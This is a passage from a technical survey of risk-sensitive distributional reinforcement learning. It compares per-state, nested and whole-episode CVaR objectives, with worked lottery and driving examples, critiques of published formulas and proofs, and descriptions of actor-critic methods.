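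## How an actor is trained on the tail estimate

A distributional critic estimates the returns that follow an action but doesn't choose the action. When there are few actions, the program can compute CVaR for each one and pick the action with the highest, so it needs no actor. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the program can't compare them all, so a separate actor network has to learn which action has the highest CVaR.

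### Choosing among a few actions

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, built the discrete version for Atari games. Their agent scores each action with a distorted average of its quantiles and picks the highest score:

a* = argmax over a of (1/K) Σ Z_{g(u_k)}(s, a), with u_k uniform on [0, 1]

The distortion function g sets which quantile levels the average covers. The score is the mean when g(u) = u, and CVaR when g(u) = αu, because every draw then lands between 0 and α. The Wang distortion is g(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + η), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A negative η shifts the draws towards bad outcomes without excluding good ones. At η = −0.75, a draw of 0.5 becomes 0.23, and the best tenth of outcomes gets about 2% of the weight.

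Suppose one action has the ten returns from the earlier example, with a mean of 6, and another always returns 5. The first action has the higher mean, but the second has the higher CVaR at every α below 0.96, so even mild risk aversion changes the choice. Dabney and colleagues fixed the number of draws, K, at 32 after informal tests in which it made little difference. In the ten-return example, though, 32 draws give the standard error of 4.4 noted earlier, so the ranking of two actions whose CVaRs differ by only a few points could change from one visit to the next.

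The agent applies the same rule when it picks the next action a′ in the critic's training target. Tang and colleagues explain why the agent can't just apply the tail rule at deployment to a critic trained for an ordinary mean-maximising policy. That critic's distribution describes the returns that follow if the agent continues with the mean-maximising policy, but an agent that picks tail-best actions follows a different policy.

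A car at a junction can stay where it is, for a return of 0, or edge forward. After edging forward, the mean-maximising policy takes the first gap, which returns 40 nine times in ten and −50 otherwise. At α = 0.1, the critic's CVaR for edging forward is −50, so the tail rule keeps the car where it is. But a cautious driver who edged forward and then waited for a larger gap might get a return of 20 every time. The mismatch between the policy the critic evaluates and the one the car follows can also make the car less safe. The critic's estimate for entering the junction may be based on the car accelerating through, while the tail rule makes it brake halfway.

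In tests on six Atari games, two risk-averse rules clearly beat the mean-maximising agent in Asterix and Assault, though the stricter one, CVaR at α = 0.1, lost some performance in Q*bert and Space Invaders. Dabney and colleagues scored all agents by average return, so the results show that risk aversion can raise the mean, but not whether it improved the agents' worst games. The reason for the gains is uncertain. The paper suggests that risk aversion may act as a rule of thumb for staying alive, which brings more reward in many games. Dabney and colleagues also did not prove that training with a distorted rule converges.

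### Passing the gradient through the action

For continuous actions, Tang and colleagues use the Gaussian critic described earlier, which outputs a mean Q(s, a) and a variance V(s, a). For returns, its CVaR formula has a minus sign:

CVaR_α(Z) = Q(s, a) − k(α) √V(s, a), with k(α) = φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

where φ is the density of the standard normal. Soft actor-critic's actor climbs the gradient of Q with respect to the action. Here the actor climbs the gradient of CVaR. For an actor that outputs a single action a = π_θ(s), with θ the network's weights, the update direction is

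E[∇_θ π_θ(s) · (∇_a Q − k(α) ∇_a V/(2√V))]

The factor in brackets gives the change in the action that would improve the tail estimate, and ∇_θ π_θ(s) converts it into changes in the actor's weights. The critic's weights stay fixed during this step.

For example, let the action be a car's speed a, with Q = 12a − 2a² and a standard deviation of 2a. The mean is highest at a = 3, where the slope of Q is zero but the standard deviation still rises by 2 per unit of speed. At α = 0.1, where k is 1.755, CVaR therefore has a slope of −3.51 at a = 3, and the update lowers the speed to 2.12. The best speed is 2.60 at α = 0.5 and 1.67 at α = 0.01.

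Errors in the critic's risk estimate carry over to the actor. In the earlier rare-failure example, the critic trained with the 2-Wasserstein loss learned only a third of the true standard deviation, so the actor's risk penalty would also be a third of its correct size. The gradient of √V also involves dividing by √V, so when V is close to zero, a small error in the slope of V can produce a large step.

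*Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the Gaussian assumption as a restriction and trains a continuous-action actor on a CVaR computed from samples of the return instead of from a closed form. The gradient still passes through the action, but it is averaged over the worst sampled returns, so the actor can respond to a second peak in the return distribution that a Gaussian would smooth away.

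### Checking the Gaussian formula

The average of a standard normal variable over all values below a threshold z is −φ(z)/Φ(z). For the worst fraction α, the threshold is z = Φ⁻¹(α) and Φ(z) = α, so the average lies k(α) = φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α standard deviations below the mean. The formula gives k(1) = 0, as it should when the average covers the whole distribution. It also gives k(0.5) = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798, which is how many standard deviations the average of the lower half lies below the mean.

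Tang and colleagues instead print φ(α)/Φ(α), which looks like the threshold formula with α in place of z. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method to safety costs and gives the correct factor. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) writes it as φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α))/α, which is equal because the normal density is symmetric. *GIN* (2022), a paper on autonomous driving, makes a different error and gives φ(Φ(α))/α, with Φ in place of Φ⁻¹.

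| Risk level α | Correct factor | φ(α)/Φ(α) | φ(Φ(α))/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.42 | 0.79 | 17.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.755 | 0.735 | 3.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.798 | 0.509 | 0.628 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.288 | 0.280 |

The factor that Tang and colleagues print for risk level α is the correct factor for risk level Φ(α), which only rises from 0.50 to 0.84 as α goes from 0 to 1. A program using their formula could therefore never focus on less than the worst half of the outcomes, and would still be mildly risk-averse at α = 1. The version in *GIN* instead makes the penalty too large at small α, for example seven times too large at α = 0.02.

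It is unclear whether the error in Tang and colleagues' formula appears only in the text or also affected their experiments. If the code contained it, the policy labelled α = 0.02 optimised roughly the worst 51% of a Gaussian return, rather than the worst 2%. Comparisons between their cautious and bold policies would still hold, because the correct and incorrect factors both fall as α rises. Anyone reimplementing the method should use the correct factor and expect different behaviour at the same nominal α.

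### One actor for many risk levels

Training a separate agent for every α would take a lot of computation, and the right level of caution may not be known in advance. Tang and colleagues therefore make α an input to both networks, so the actor becomes π(s, α) and the critic outputs Q(s, a, α) and V(s, a, α). An operator can then make the trained actor drive more cautiously by lowering α.

The actor needs α as an input because the best action depends on it. The critic needs it too because the return depends on how the agent will act later, even though the rewards and the environment are the same at every α. Edging into the junction leads to one return distribution if the driver will take any gap and another if the driver will wait for a large one. Without α, the critic would have to blend these distributions, which would recreate the mismatch between critic and policy described above.

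This design can reuse stored experience across values of α because, in state s, the α used during collection affects the transition (s, a, r, s′) only through the choice of a, which the one-step target takes as given. The program can form a target at any α by computing a′ = π(s′, α) and evaluating the critic at that same α. One stored near-miss can thus help train both cautious and bold policies. Coverage is still a limit, because cautious driving rarely reaches some states that bold driving visits often, and the networks have to generalise between the states common under each.

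### What the policy-gradient theorem proves

Tang and colleagues support their actor update with a policy-gradient theorem. For the mean, such a theorem answers an obvious objection: changing the actor's weights changes not only the current action but also all later ones, and the update seems to ignore the later ones. The usual proof starts by differentiating the Bellman equation:

∇_θ Q(s, π(s)) = ∇_θ π(s) · ∇_a Q(s, a) + γE[∇_θ Q(s′, π(s′))]

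The first term is the effect of the current action. The second has the same form as the left-hand side, one step later, so repeatedly substituting the equation into itself gives a discounted sum of first terms over the states the agent visits. The local updates to each action therefore add up to the full gradient of the mean return.

This works because the mean of a mixture is the average of the means, but CVaR lacks this property. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state whose return is always 0 or one whose return is always 10, with no discounting. At α = 0.5, the CVaR of the return is 0, because the worst half of the outcomes are all 0. The average of the two successors' CVaRs is 5, so a proof that replaced Q with CVaR in the recursion would rely on a false equation.

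Tang and colleagues' proof assumes that both the policy and the transitions are deterministic. The recursion holds under those assumptions, but only because nothing is random. Each action leads to one known state, so the return is a single number, its variance is 0 and CVaR equals the mean at every α. The theorem then reduces to the known result for the mean. It does not justify the update in traffic with random drivers, which the method is meant for.

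A correct gradient must account for which outcomes are in the tail. In the example, a small improvement to the state worth 10 does nothing for CVaR, while an improvement to the state worth 0 raises it by the full amount. The gradient should therefore give the first state weight 0 and the second weight 1, although the agent visits them equally often. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (Tamar, Chow and colleagues, 2015) derives gradients for coherent measures in general, both for the whole episode and for risk applied step by step. Luo and Delage note that with a stochastic policy, these gradients require perturbed transition probabilities, which makes the algorithms much more complex.

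*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* describes a simpler method, which samples N complete episodes and raises the average return of the worst αN. This puts the weight on the right episodes but discards the rest, so at α = 0.05, 950 of every 1,000 episodes contribute nothing. Tang and colleagues' update uses every transition in the buffer and pushes each action towards a better estimated tail from its own state. Their theorem does not establish which overall objective this update optimizes.

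### Left turns, merges and collision penalties

Tang and colleagues tested the method in their driving simulator on two tasks, a left turn and a merge. A single trained controller ranged from conservative at low α to riskier at high α. This supports using α as an input, regardless of exactly what its values mean.

They then changed the simulation parameters so that the traffic differed strongly from the training traffic. They report that their risk-averse policies generalised significantly better than other reinforcement learning methods. This tests robustness rather than CVaR itself, since the changed traffic need not resemble the worst fraction of the training traffic. Some benefit is still plausible, because a driver who leaves larger gaps has more room for error when other cars behave unexpectedly.

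The merging results show how much that caution can reduce success. At α = 0.02, the policy succeeded in only 1% to 7% of episodes under changed traffic, although the paper describes the success rate as high. A car that almost never completes its merge can keep its collision rate low by waiting, so collision rates alone are a poor measure of how well such a policy drives. A fair comparison would match the methods on success rate and compare their collision rates, or match them on collision rate and compare their success rates.

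An alternative to tail training is to keep the mean objective and increase the penalty for collisions. Tang and colleagues tried larger penalties, including −1000, and the resulting policies were over-cautious. To see why this might happen, suppose a completed turn returns 40 and waiting returns 0. With the simulator's penalty of −50, turning has the higher mean as long as the probability of a collision is below 44%. With −1000, the limit falls to 3.8%. An untrained driver will usually crash more often than that, so the agent may learn to wait before it has learned to turn well.

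But CVaR can be just as strict. With the original penalty of −50, a turn has a positive CVaR only if its collision probability is below 0.44α. At α = 0.02 that limit is 0.9%, tighter than under the −1000 penalty. In this example the −1000 penalty corresponds to an α of about 0.09, so the penalty experiment does not show that tail training avoids over-caution in general. The more convincing advantage of α is that an operator can adjust it after training, whereas a new collision penalty changes the rewards and requires retraining the agent.

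## Why a tail computed at each state differs from the tail of the whole episode

An agent that follows Tang and colleagues' update improves the estimated CVaR of the return from every state it visits. This doesn't in general produce the best CVaR for the whole episode, nor does it optimise the other standard risk objective, which applies CVaR afresh at every step.

### Three ways to apply a risk measure over time

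Let ρ be a risk measure such as CVaR at level α. The whole-episode (static) objective applies it once, to the total return from the start:

maximise ρ(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The nested (dynamic) objective applies it at every step, to the reward plus the discounted, risk-adjusted value of what follows:

maximise ρ(r₀ + γρ(r₁ + γρ(r₂ + …)))

The per-state (iterated) rule specifies how the agent chooses actions rather than an objective to maximize. In each state, the agent picks the action whose return has the highest ρ, assuming that it will keep following the same rule afterwards. Dabney and colleagues' Atari agent chooses actions this way, and Tang and colleagues' actor approaches the rule by gradient steps. The nested objective also uses ρ at every state, but it passes a single number back from later states to earlier ones, while the rule's critic passes back whole distributions. If ρ is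 the mean, the per-state rule, the nested objective and the whole-episode objective all lead to the same policy.

### A lottery on which they disagree

In this example, α = 0.5 and there is no discounting. The episode moves from the start to state A or state B with probability 1/2 each. In B, the total return is 10. In A, the agent chooses between a certain return of 1 and a gamble that returns 0 or 4 with equal probability.

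The worst half of the gamble's outcomes are 0, so the per-state rule selects the sure 1. The episode then returns 1 or 10, and its CVaR is 1. If the agent gambles instead, the worst half of all episodes is split equally between returns of 0 and 4, so the CVaR is 2. The per-state rule therefore selects the policy with the lower CVaR over the whole episode.

The per-state rule is wrong here because it takes a tail inside a state that already lies in the tail. Every outcome at A is worse than the 10 at B, and the agent reaches A half the time, so the worst half of all episodes is exactly the episodes that pass through A. The objective is the average over those episodes, so the agent should be risk-neutral at A. The per-state rule instead uses only the worst half of them.

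In this lottery, a level of α for the episode corresponds to a level of 2α at A, up to a maximum of 1. The gamble is better than the guaranteed 1 when the level applied at A is above 2/3. The gamble is therefore better under the whole-episode objective when α is above 1/3, but the per-state rule selects it only when α is above 2/3.

Now suppose the agent must gamble at A, and chooses at the start between this lottery and a sure total of 1. Under the per-state rule, CVaR is computed from the full distribution of the lottery and equals 2, so the agent chooses the lottery. Under the nested objective, A is worth 0, so the lottery becomes an even chance of 0 or 10. That is also worth 0, so the agent takes the sure total.

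| Decision at α = 0.5 | Whole-episode | Nested | Per-state rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| At A: gamble or sure 1 | gamble (2 against 1) | sure 1 (0 against 1) | sure 1 (0 against 1) |
| At the start: lottery with forced gamble, or sure 1 | lottery (2 against 1) | sure 1 (0 against 1) | lottery (2 against 1) |

The per-state rule differs from the whole-episode objective in one decision and from the nested objective in the other, so in general it optimises neither.

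### Lim and Malik's result

Lim and Malik (2022) proved this in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* with similar counterexamples. In one of them, the agent receives 1 with probability 1 − p and otherwise reaches a state where it can take a tiny sure reward ε or try again for the 1 at the same odds. The rule picks the wrong action when α lies between p² + ε and p. With p = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.4, it takes the 0.01, which gives the episode a CVaR of 0.01, whereas trying again would give 0.375.

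The best policy here is to try again, which requires no memory of earlier rewards. Lim and Malik stress that the rule can fail even when the best policy depends only on the current state and never changes over time. The examples use exact return distributions, so a more accurate critic would not help. However, the proposition is only that the rule fails in some problems. Moghimi and Ku extend the criticism to online and offline actor-critic methods that replace Q with a risk measure of the return.

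### Time consistency

A way of evaluating plans is time-consistent if it never reverses a preference that holds in every state the agent could reach next. Whole-episode CVaR violates this in the first lottery. From B, the plan to gamble at A and the plan to take the sure 1 are equally good. From A, the sure 1 is better when CVaR is recomputed there at α = 0.5, but from the start, the plan to gamble is better.

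An agent that makes the whole-episode plan and sticks to it achieves the CVaR of 2. It reverses its choice only if it recomputes the plan at A with the original α. With α = 1 at A, it would still gamble. Moghimi and Ku describe this as a risk level that changes implicitly with the observed path. In the lottery, the appropriate level is 1 at A and 0 at B, which averages to the original 0.5.

The nested objective is time-consistent because it computes a plan's current value from its values in the next states, and raising those values can never lower the current one. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that apply static risk measures repeatedly.

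The per-state rule is consistent in the weaker sense that its critic correctly predicts what the agent will do later. But at the start of the first lottery, the agent would prefer a different choice at A from the one it will make there.

### Why the best policy depends on past rewards

In the first lottery, the best whole-episode policy needs only the current state, because A and B are separate states. Suppose instead that the agent receives 0 or 10 with equal probability and then always arrives at A, with the same two options as before. At α = 0.75, the four possible plans give the following results:

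| After receiving 0 | After receiving 10 | CVaR of the total |
|---|---|---|
| gamble | sure 1 | 5.00 |
| gamble | gamble | 4.67 |
| sure 1 | sure 1 | 4.33 |
| sure 1 | gamble | 4.00 |

The best plan takes different actions in the same state. A policy that depends only on the state can't do this, and even one that randomizes its action at A can't exceed 4.67.

The formula for CVaR with a threshold y explains why. For a fixed y, which is 11 for the best plan, the agent minimises the expected shortfall of its total below y. After receiving 0, it will fall short whatever it does, and each extra unit reduces the shortfall by one, so it should maximise the mean. After receiving 10, it should take the sure 1, which brings it exactly to 11, because the gamble leaves it short half the time and exceeding 11 has no benefit. If it had received 20, neither option could bring it below 11, so the choice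 would not matter.

Moghimi and Ku write that the agent becomes more cautious after good luck, whereas Lim and Malik write that it can take more risk once it has collected enough reward. They can both be right, because as accumulated reward grows, the agent goes from being risk-neutral to being cautious near the threshold, and then becomes indifferent above it.

Past rewards also matter for other whole-episode measures, as *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) shows for VaR and *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows for a combination of mean and variance. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) proves, for the static measures it covers, that an optimal policy depends on the history only through the accumulated cost. The usual remedy is therefore to add this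 total to the state. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz survey this approach alongside the nested one in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023).

### Measures that need no such memory

Luo and Delage state that the best policy depends on history for most whole-episode measures, with the mean, the worst possible outcome and the best possible outcome as exceptions. These three are exceptions because adding a past reward to every possible total raises each measure by the same amount for every action, and each can be computed backwards from state to state.

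The source that Luo and Delage cite for this list addresses a different problem. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) study an agent that does not know the transition probabilities. They average the return over chance outcomes and apply the risk measure only to the uncertainty about those probabilities. They consider measures that depend only on the distribution and never fall when every outcome improves. Of these, they find that only the worst and best cases satisfy a Bellman equation in every problem of this kind when the unknown probabilities stay fixed over time. The mean also does so when the probabilities are redrawn at each step.

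Part of Benyamine and colleagues' argument applies to CVaR by analogy. They show that a Bellman equation forces the value of a sum of independent risks to equal the sum of their separate values, and CVaR violates this condition, as the earlier example of two independent gambles showed. But they do not claim a result about the tail of chance outcomes, and they leave open whether having a Bellman equation is equivalent to having an optimal policy that does not depend on history.

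For ordinary chance risk there is at least one more family to consider, the entropic risk measure:

ρ(Z) = −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λZ)]

For the entropic risk measure, a larger λ > 0 means more caution, and for small λ the measure is roughly the mean minus λ/2 times the variance. Since exp(−λ(x + Z)) equals exp(−λx) exp(−λZ), where Z is the future return, a past reward x multiplies the expectation for every action by the same factor and cannot change the choice. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) reports that only this family satisfies a recursion like the Bellman equation. The mean, the worst case and the best case fit this claim because they are the family's limits as λ goes to zero, plus infinity and minus infinity. *Provably Efficient Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Observation* (2024) shows that, without discounting,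 the whole-episode and nested versions coincide for a deterministic policy and a fixed starting state.

With discounting, rewards from step t onward enter the total with a factor of γᵗ, so the effective caution at that step is λγᵗ. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent offered the options at A would take the sure 1 up to step 4 and the gamble from step 5 onward. The agent therefore needs to know the time, but not its past rewards. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that dynamic programming still works for exponential utility with discounting, but the resulting policy is no longer stationary. The factor γᵗ has no effect only when λ = 0 or λ = ±∞, which give the mean and the two extremes. Luo and Delage's list therefore looks right for discounted problems and policies that ignore both the time and past rewards, though this argument for it differs from the one they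 cite.

### The case for each objective

The main advantage of a whole-episode objective is that its value has a meaning outside the algorithm. At α = 0.05, it is the average result of the worst 5% of episodes, which an operator can estimate from records. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) argues that this matches how people understand risk in practice.

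A nested value can't be read this way, and it can differ between two lotteries whose totals have the same distribution. The nested value of the forced lottery would be 2 if a single draw decided between 10, 4 and 0, but it is 0 when the lottery has two stages. Applying CVaR repeatedly can also compound the caution. At α = 0.5, the whole-episode objective can at most double the weight of a sequence of events, but ten nested steps can multiply it by 1,024.

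Nesting can also overestimate the CVaR of the whole episode. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 only if it succeeds at two steps, each with probability 0.7. At α = 0.5, the success rate in the worst half of outcomes at each step is 0.4, so the nested value is 0.4² = 0.16. The CVaR of the whole episode is 0, because the agent fails in 51% of episodes. Lim and Malik give examples of errors in both directions, so it is hard to choose a nested α that corresponds to a desired tail.

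In return, the nested objective has a Bellman equation on the original states and an optimal policy that needs no memory. Its plans also remain optimal when re-evaluated later, which matters if people will review them. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* notes that economists prefer dynamic criteria for managing cash flows, where intermediate outcomes matter as well as the final total.

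The whole-episode objective can also be unsafe, because after enough bad luck it makes the agent neutral towards further risk. That is reasonable for an investment fund judged on its annual result. It is harder to defend for a delivery robot near a pedestrian, who should not face more danger because of the robot's earlier losses. Whole-episode CVaR seems the better default when the total is what matters, but it should not be the only protection when each step can harm someone new.

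The per-state rule has neither advantage, but it is convenient because it needs only a distributional critic and a small change to how the agent chooses actions.

### When the gap is small

All three approaches agree at α = 1, as α approaches 0, and when a single step contains all the randomness. The per-state rule also finds a whole-episode optimum if, in each state, one action has the highest CVaR at every level, because the level then doesn't affect which action is best. The rule can fail only when the ranking of actions changes with the level and earlier random outcomes move the relevant level away from α.

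Lim and Malik's simplest experiment shows how wide the affected range of α can be. The agent makes three decisions in a row, each between two Gaussian rewards, one with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and the other with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. With γ = 0.9, they report that the best fixed policy switches to the riskier action at α ≈ 0.625, whereas the per-state rule makes this switch in the last state at about 0.83. The closed-form CVaR for Gaussian returns gives 0.65 and 0.81 for the two switches. At α = 0.75, the rule's policy has a CVaR of about 1.90 and the best fixed policy about 2.05, a loss of 7%. Outside the range between the two switches, the rule does no worse than the best fixed policy.

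Lim and Malik's method, which tracks past rewards through a moving threshold, beat the per-state rule at every level they tested, from about 0.5 to 0.9. Near the ends of that range, the advantage must come from something other than the rule's choice between fixed policies, such as estimation errors or the new method's use of past rewards. The method's guarantee assumes a unique best policy that needs no memory, and Lim and Malik leave open whether the method converges. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) adds that errors in the learned distribution distort the threshold.

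They also trained agents to decide when to exercise stock options, using a price simulator fitted to ten large US stocks. The new method outperformed the per-state rule, most clearly at low α. The agent receives no reward until it exercises, so the gap does not depend on early rewards and can arise because the per-state rule redefines the tail at each new price. The advantage also appeared on real prices from 2016 to 2019, but each policy was tested on only ten episodes per stock, so at α = 0.2 the tail contained just two episodes.

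In the Atari game Asterix, Lim and Malik trained three agents with each method for 30 million steps and tested each agent on 100 games. At α = 0.25, the per-state rule did worse than ordinary mean-maximising training on both the mean and the CVaR of the discounted return, while their method had the best CVaR overall. Dabney and colleagues had found that the per-state rule achieved a higher mean score than ordinary training in the same game. Lim and Malik warn that longer training could change their result, so neither experiment settles how much the choice of objective matters in large tasks.

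## Optimising the tail of the whole episode

The per-state rule uses the same α in every state, but the whole-episode objective needs different levels of caution depending on how the episode has gone. Researchers have tried to fix this by adding either the reward so far or a changing risk level to the state. Adding the reward so far makes it possible to find the best policy, whereas adding a risk level can miss it, despite published proofs to the contrary.

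### Fixing the threshold first

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, worked out the standard remedy for discounted costs ("average value-at-risk" is another name for CVaR). For returns, it starts from the threshold formula for CVaR and maximises over the policy as well:

max over π of CVaR_α(Z) = max over y of { y − (1/α) · min over π of E[(y − Z)₊] }

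Because the order of two maximisations doesn't matter, a program can fix y, find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below y, and then compare different values of y. For a fixed y, finding the policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

In the first lottery of the previous section, where α is 0.5, the agent reaches A half the time and chooses between a sure reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 4. At y = 4, the sure reward falls short by 3, while the gamble falls short by 4 half the time, for an expected shortfall of 2, so the agent should gamble. The reward at B is 10, which never falls short. The expected shortfall over the whole episode is therefore 1, and the formula gives 4 − 1/0.5 = 2, the correct CVaR.

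| Threshold y | Shortfall at A, sure 1 | Shortfall at A, gamble | Formula's value with the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 11 | 10 | 0 |

The value is at its maximum of 2 for every y from 4 to 10. But it is also flat between 1 and 2, so a search that started there and only moved uphill would stop at the sure reward. For any single policy, the formula is concave in y and has no such false maxima. Taking the best policy at each y removes the concavity, so the search has to cover the whole range of y.

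### What the agent and the replay buffer must remember

With discounting, an agent that needs a total of y and receives r must get (y − r)/γ from the next step onward. At γ = 0.9, an agent that needs 10 and receives 1 still needs 10 afterwards, because later rewards count for less. If L(s, y) is the smallest expected shortfall from state s, then

L(s, y) = min over a of γE[L(s′, (y − r)/γ)]

and at the end of the episode L is simply y₊, the part of the threshold that remains unmet. A policy that sees both s and the remaining threshold needs no other memory.

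If the threshold y is fixed, the state needs only one extra number. Moghimi and Ku's method changes y during training, so it adds two numbers, the discounted reward so far (x) and the elapsed discount (γᵗ). After each reward r, x becomes x + γᵗr. For any y, the remaining threshold at step t is (y − x)/γᵗ.

The replay buffer must therefore store x and γᵗ with each transition, which becomes (s, x, γᵗ, a, r, s′). The program can compute the next values of x and γᵗ from these entries. Storing x rather than the remaining threshold keeps old data usable when y changes. An existing buffer of shuffled transitions is harder to use, because x can be reconstructed only if the buffer also records each transition's episode and step.

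Past reward does not affect the environment, however, so a program can also attach an invented x to a stored transition and work out what would have followed. One transition can then serve as training data for many thresholds. The recorded x is still useful because it shows which combinations of state and past reward actually occur.

### Carrying a risk level in the state

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, added a risk level to the state instead. They built on a formula by Pflug and Pichler that splits the CVaR of a fixed policy across the possible next states. For returns it reads

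CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of Σ p(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_{αξ(s′)}(Z | s′)

where p(s′) is the probability of next state s′. The factors ξ(s′) lie between 0 and 1/α and average to 1. Each factor changes both the weight of a next state and the risk level that applies there. In the lottery, the minimum has ξ = 2 at A and ξ = 0 at B. The level at A is then 0.5 × 2 = 1, as in the previous section, and the CVaR is the gamble's mean of 2.

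One can read the minimisation as a game against an adversary who makes bad transitions more likely. The adversary multiplies transition probabilities by factors whose product along any path through the episode can be at most 1/α, which is 20 at α = 0.05. An adversary who makes one bad event four times as likely can then multiply the probability of later ones by at most five in total. Under the nested objective, the limit would apply to each step separately.

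Chow and colleagues conclude that minimising the CVaR of cost also protects against modelling errors within this budget. The equivalence requires an adversary with memory, although in their notation each change depends only on the current and next states. Suppose two fair coin flips each cost 0 or 1, and the state does not record the first result. At α = 0.75 the CVaR of the total cost is 4/3, but an adversary who forgets the first flip can raise the expected cost only to 7/6.

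Chow and colleagues insert a choice of action into the formula to find a policy. Their algorithm computes a value for each state at a grid of risk levels, interpolates between these values, and lets the agent pick the best action for its current level. The method was attractive because the extra variable always lies between 0 and 1 and a single run covers every α. They presented it as globally optimal up to the interpolation error, and several later papers adopted it.

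### Where the risk-level method fails

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the method can fail no matter how fine the grid is. In its counterexample, α is 0.5 and the episode starts in one of two states with equal probability. One state gives a reward of 10. In the other, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise.

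The best policy takes the sure 0, which gives a CVaR of 0. With the gamble, the worst half of all episodes consists of the −50s and some of the 10s, so the CVaR is −14. The risk-level method nevertheless gives an optimum of 4. The table shows each action's value for different weights that the adversary might put on the state with the choice.

| Weight on the choice state | Value with sure 0 | Value with gamble |
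|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 |

A policy must be fixed before its worst half of episodes can be identified. The adversary therefore responds to the policy, choosing a weight of 1 against the sure reward and 0.4 against the gamble, and the agent can guarantee at most 0. The algorithm reverses the order and lets the agent respond to the weight. A weight of 1 would now make the agent gamble for a value of 40, so the adversary chooses 0.6 instead, which gives a value of 4.

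The mistake can also produce a bad policy. The adversary stops raising the weight at 0.6, where the agent would switch actions. The two actions tie there, so the program may pick the gamble, whose true CVaR is −14.

The threshold method avoids this problem because it combines two maximisations, whereas the risk-level method swaps the order of a maximum and a minimum. Hau and colleagues confirm that their result does not affect methods that track accumulated reward. They also prove that the risk-level formula is correct for evaluating a fixed policy, and suggest that this is why earlier work missed the error. A similar formula does work for choosing policies under VaR, because it takes a maximum over risk levels instead of a minimum.

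### A whole-episode actor-critic

The threshold method needs a good y, and the best y depends on the policy. Moghimi and Ku alternate between the two in an off-policy actor-critic that handles any spectral risk measure with bounded weights. They replace the return z with a concave score h(z). For CVaR the score is

h(z) = y − (y − z)₊/α

which rises with slope 1/α below the threshold and is flat above it. A general spectral measure needs several thresholds, which come from the critic's N quantiles qᵢ of the whole-episode return:

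h(z) = Σ (φ((i−1)/N) − φ(i/N)) · min(z, qᵢ) + constant

For half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.2, the slope is 3 below VaR and 0.5 above it, so an extra unit of return counts six times as much in the bad tail as outside it. A program should treat φ(1) as 0 in this formula, because otherwise the last term, which contains the mean's share of the mixture, vanishes.

Training alternates between an outer and an inner stage. In the outer stage, the program evaluates the critic at the start state and recomputes h from the resulting quantiles. This takes no gradient steps because the best h for a given return distribution has a closed form. In the experiments, the outer stage runs every 500 time steps.

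The inner stage keeps h fixed and trains the networks:

1. The agent acts in the environment and stores transitions that include x and γᵗ.
2. The program draws a batch of 256 transitions and gets the next action a′ from a slowly changing copy of the actor.
3. Two target critics each predict a return distribution for (s′, a′). The program scores both with h and keeps the whole distribution with the lower score.
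4. Both critics train towards r + γZ(s′, a′) with the quantile Huber loss, using 50 quantiles.
5. Less often, the actor trains to increase the expected score.

The actor evaluates an action by

E[h(x + γᵗZ(s, a))]/γᵗ

Multiplying the return from step t onward by γᵗ and adding x gives the total for the whole episode, which is the input to h. Dividing by γᵗ keeps the gradients for late decisions from becoming very small.

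The critic learns ordinary returns, so its training does not have to restart when h changes. Choosing between the twin critics by score also makes the pessimism about critic errors depend on the risk measure, so a critic that predicts a worse tail can be chosen even if its mean is higher.

Moghimi and Ku built two online versions, AC-SRM with a random policy and TD3-SRM with a deterministic one. TD3 is an off-policy actor-critic that, like soft actor-critic, uses twin critics, but it has no entropy bonus. The actor's gradient in TD3-SRM is approximately

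E[∇_θ π_θ(s) · E[φ(F(x + γᵗZ)) ∇_a Z(s, a)]]

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the whole-episode return. Tang and colleagues' update picks out the tail of the returns from the current state. Here the weight of each outcome depends on its rank among all episodes. In the lottery at α = 0.5, every outcome at A has weight 2 and the outcome at B has weight 0, so the agent is risk-neutral at A, as it should be.

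Because pure CVaR ignores everything above the tail, most of the experiments use a mixture of mean and CVaR.

The policy-gradient formula in AC-SRM averages over actions from the current policy, but the published pseudocode applies it to actions from the buffer without importance weights. The update therefore gives too much weight to actions that older policies favoured. TD3-SRM, the deterministic version, avoids this by using the current actor to compute a new action for each stored state, so only the distribution of states differs from the current policy's.

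### What the convergence theorems cover

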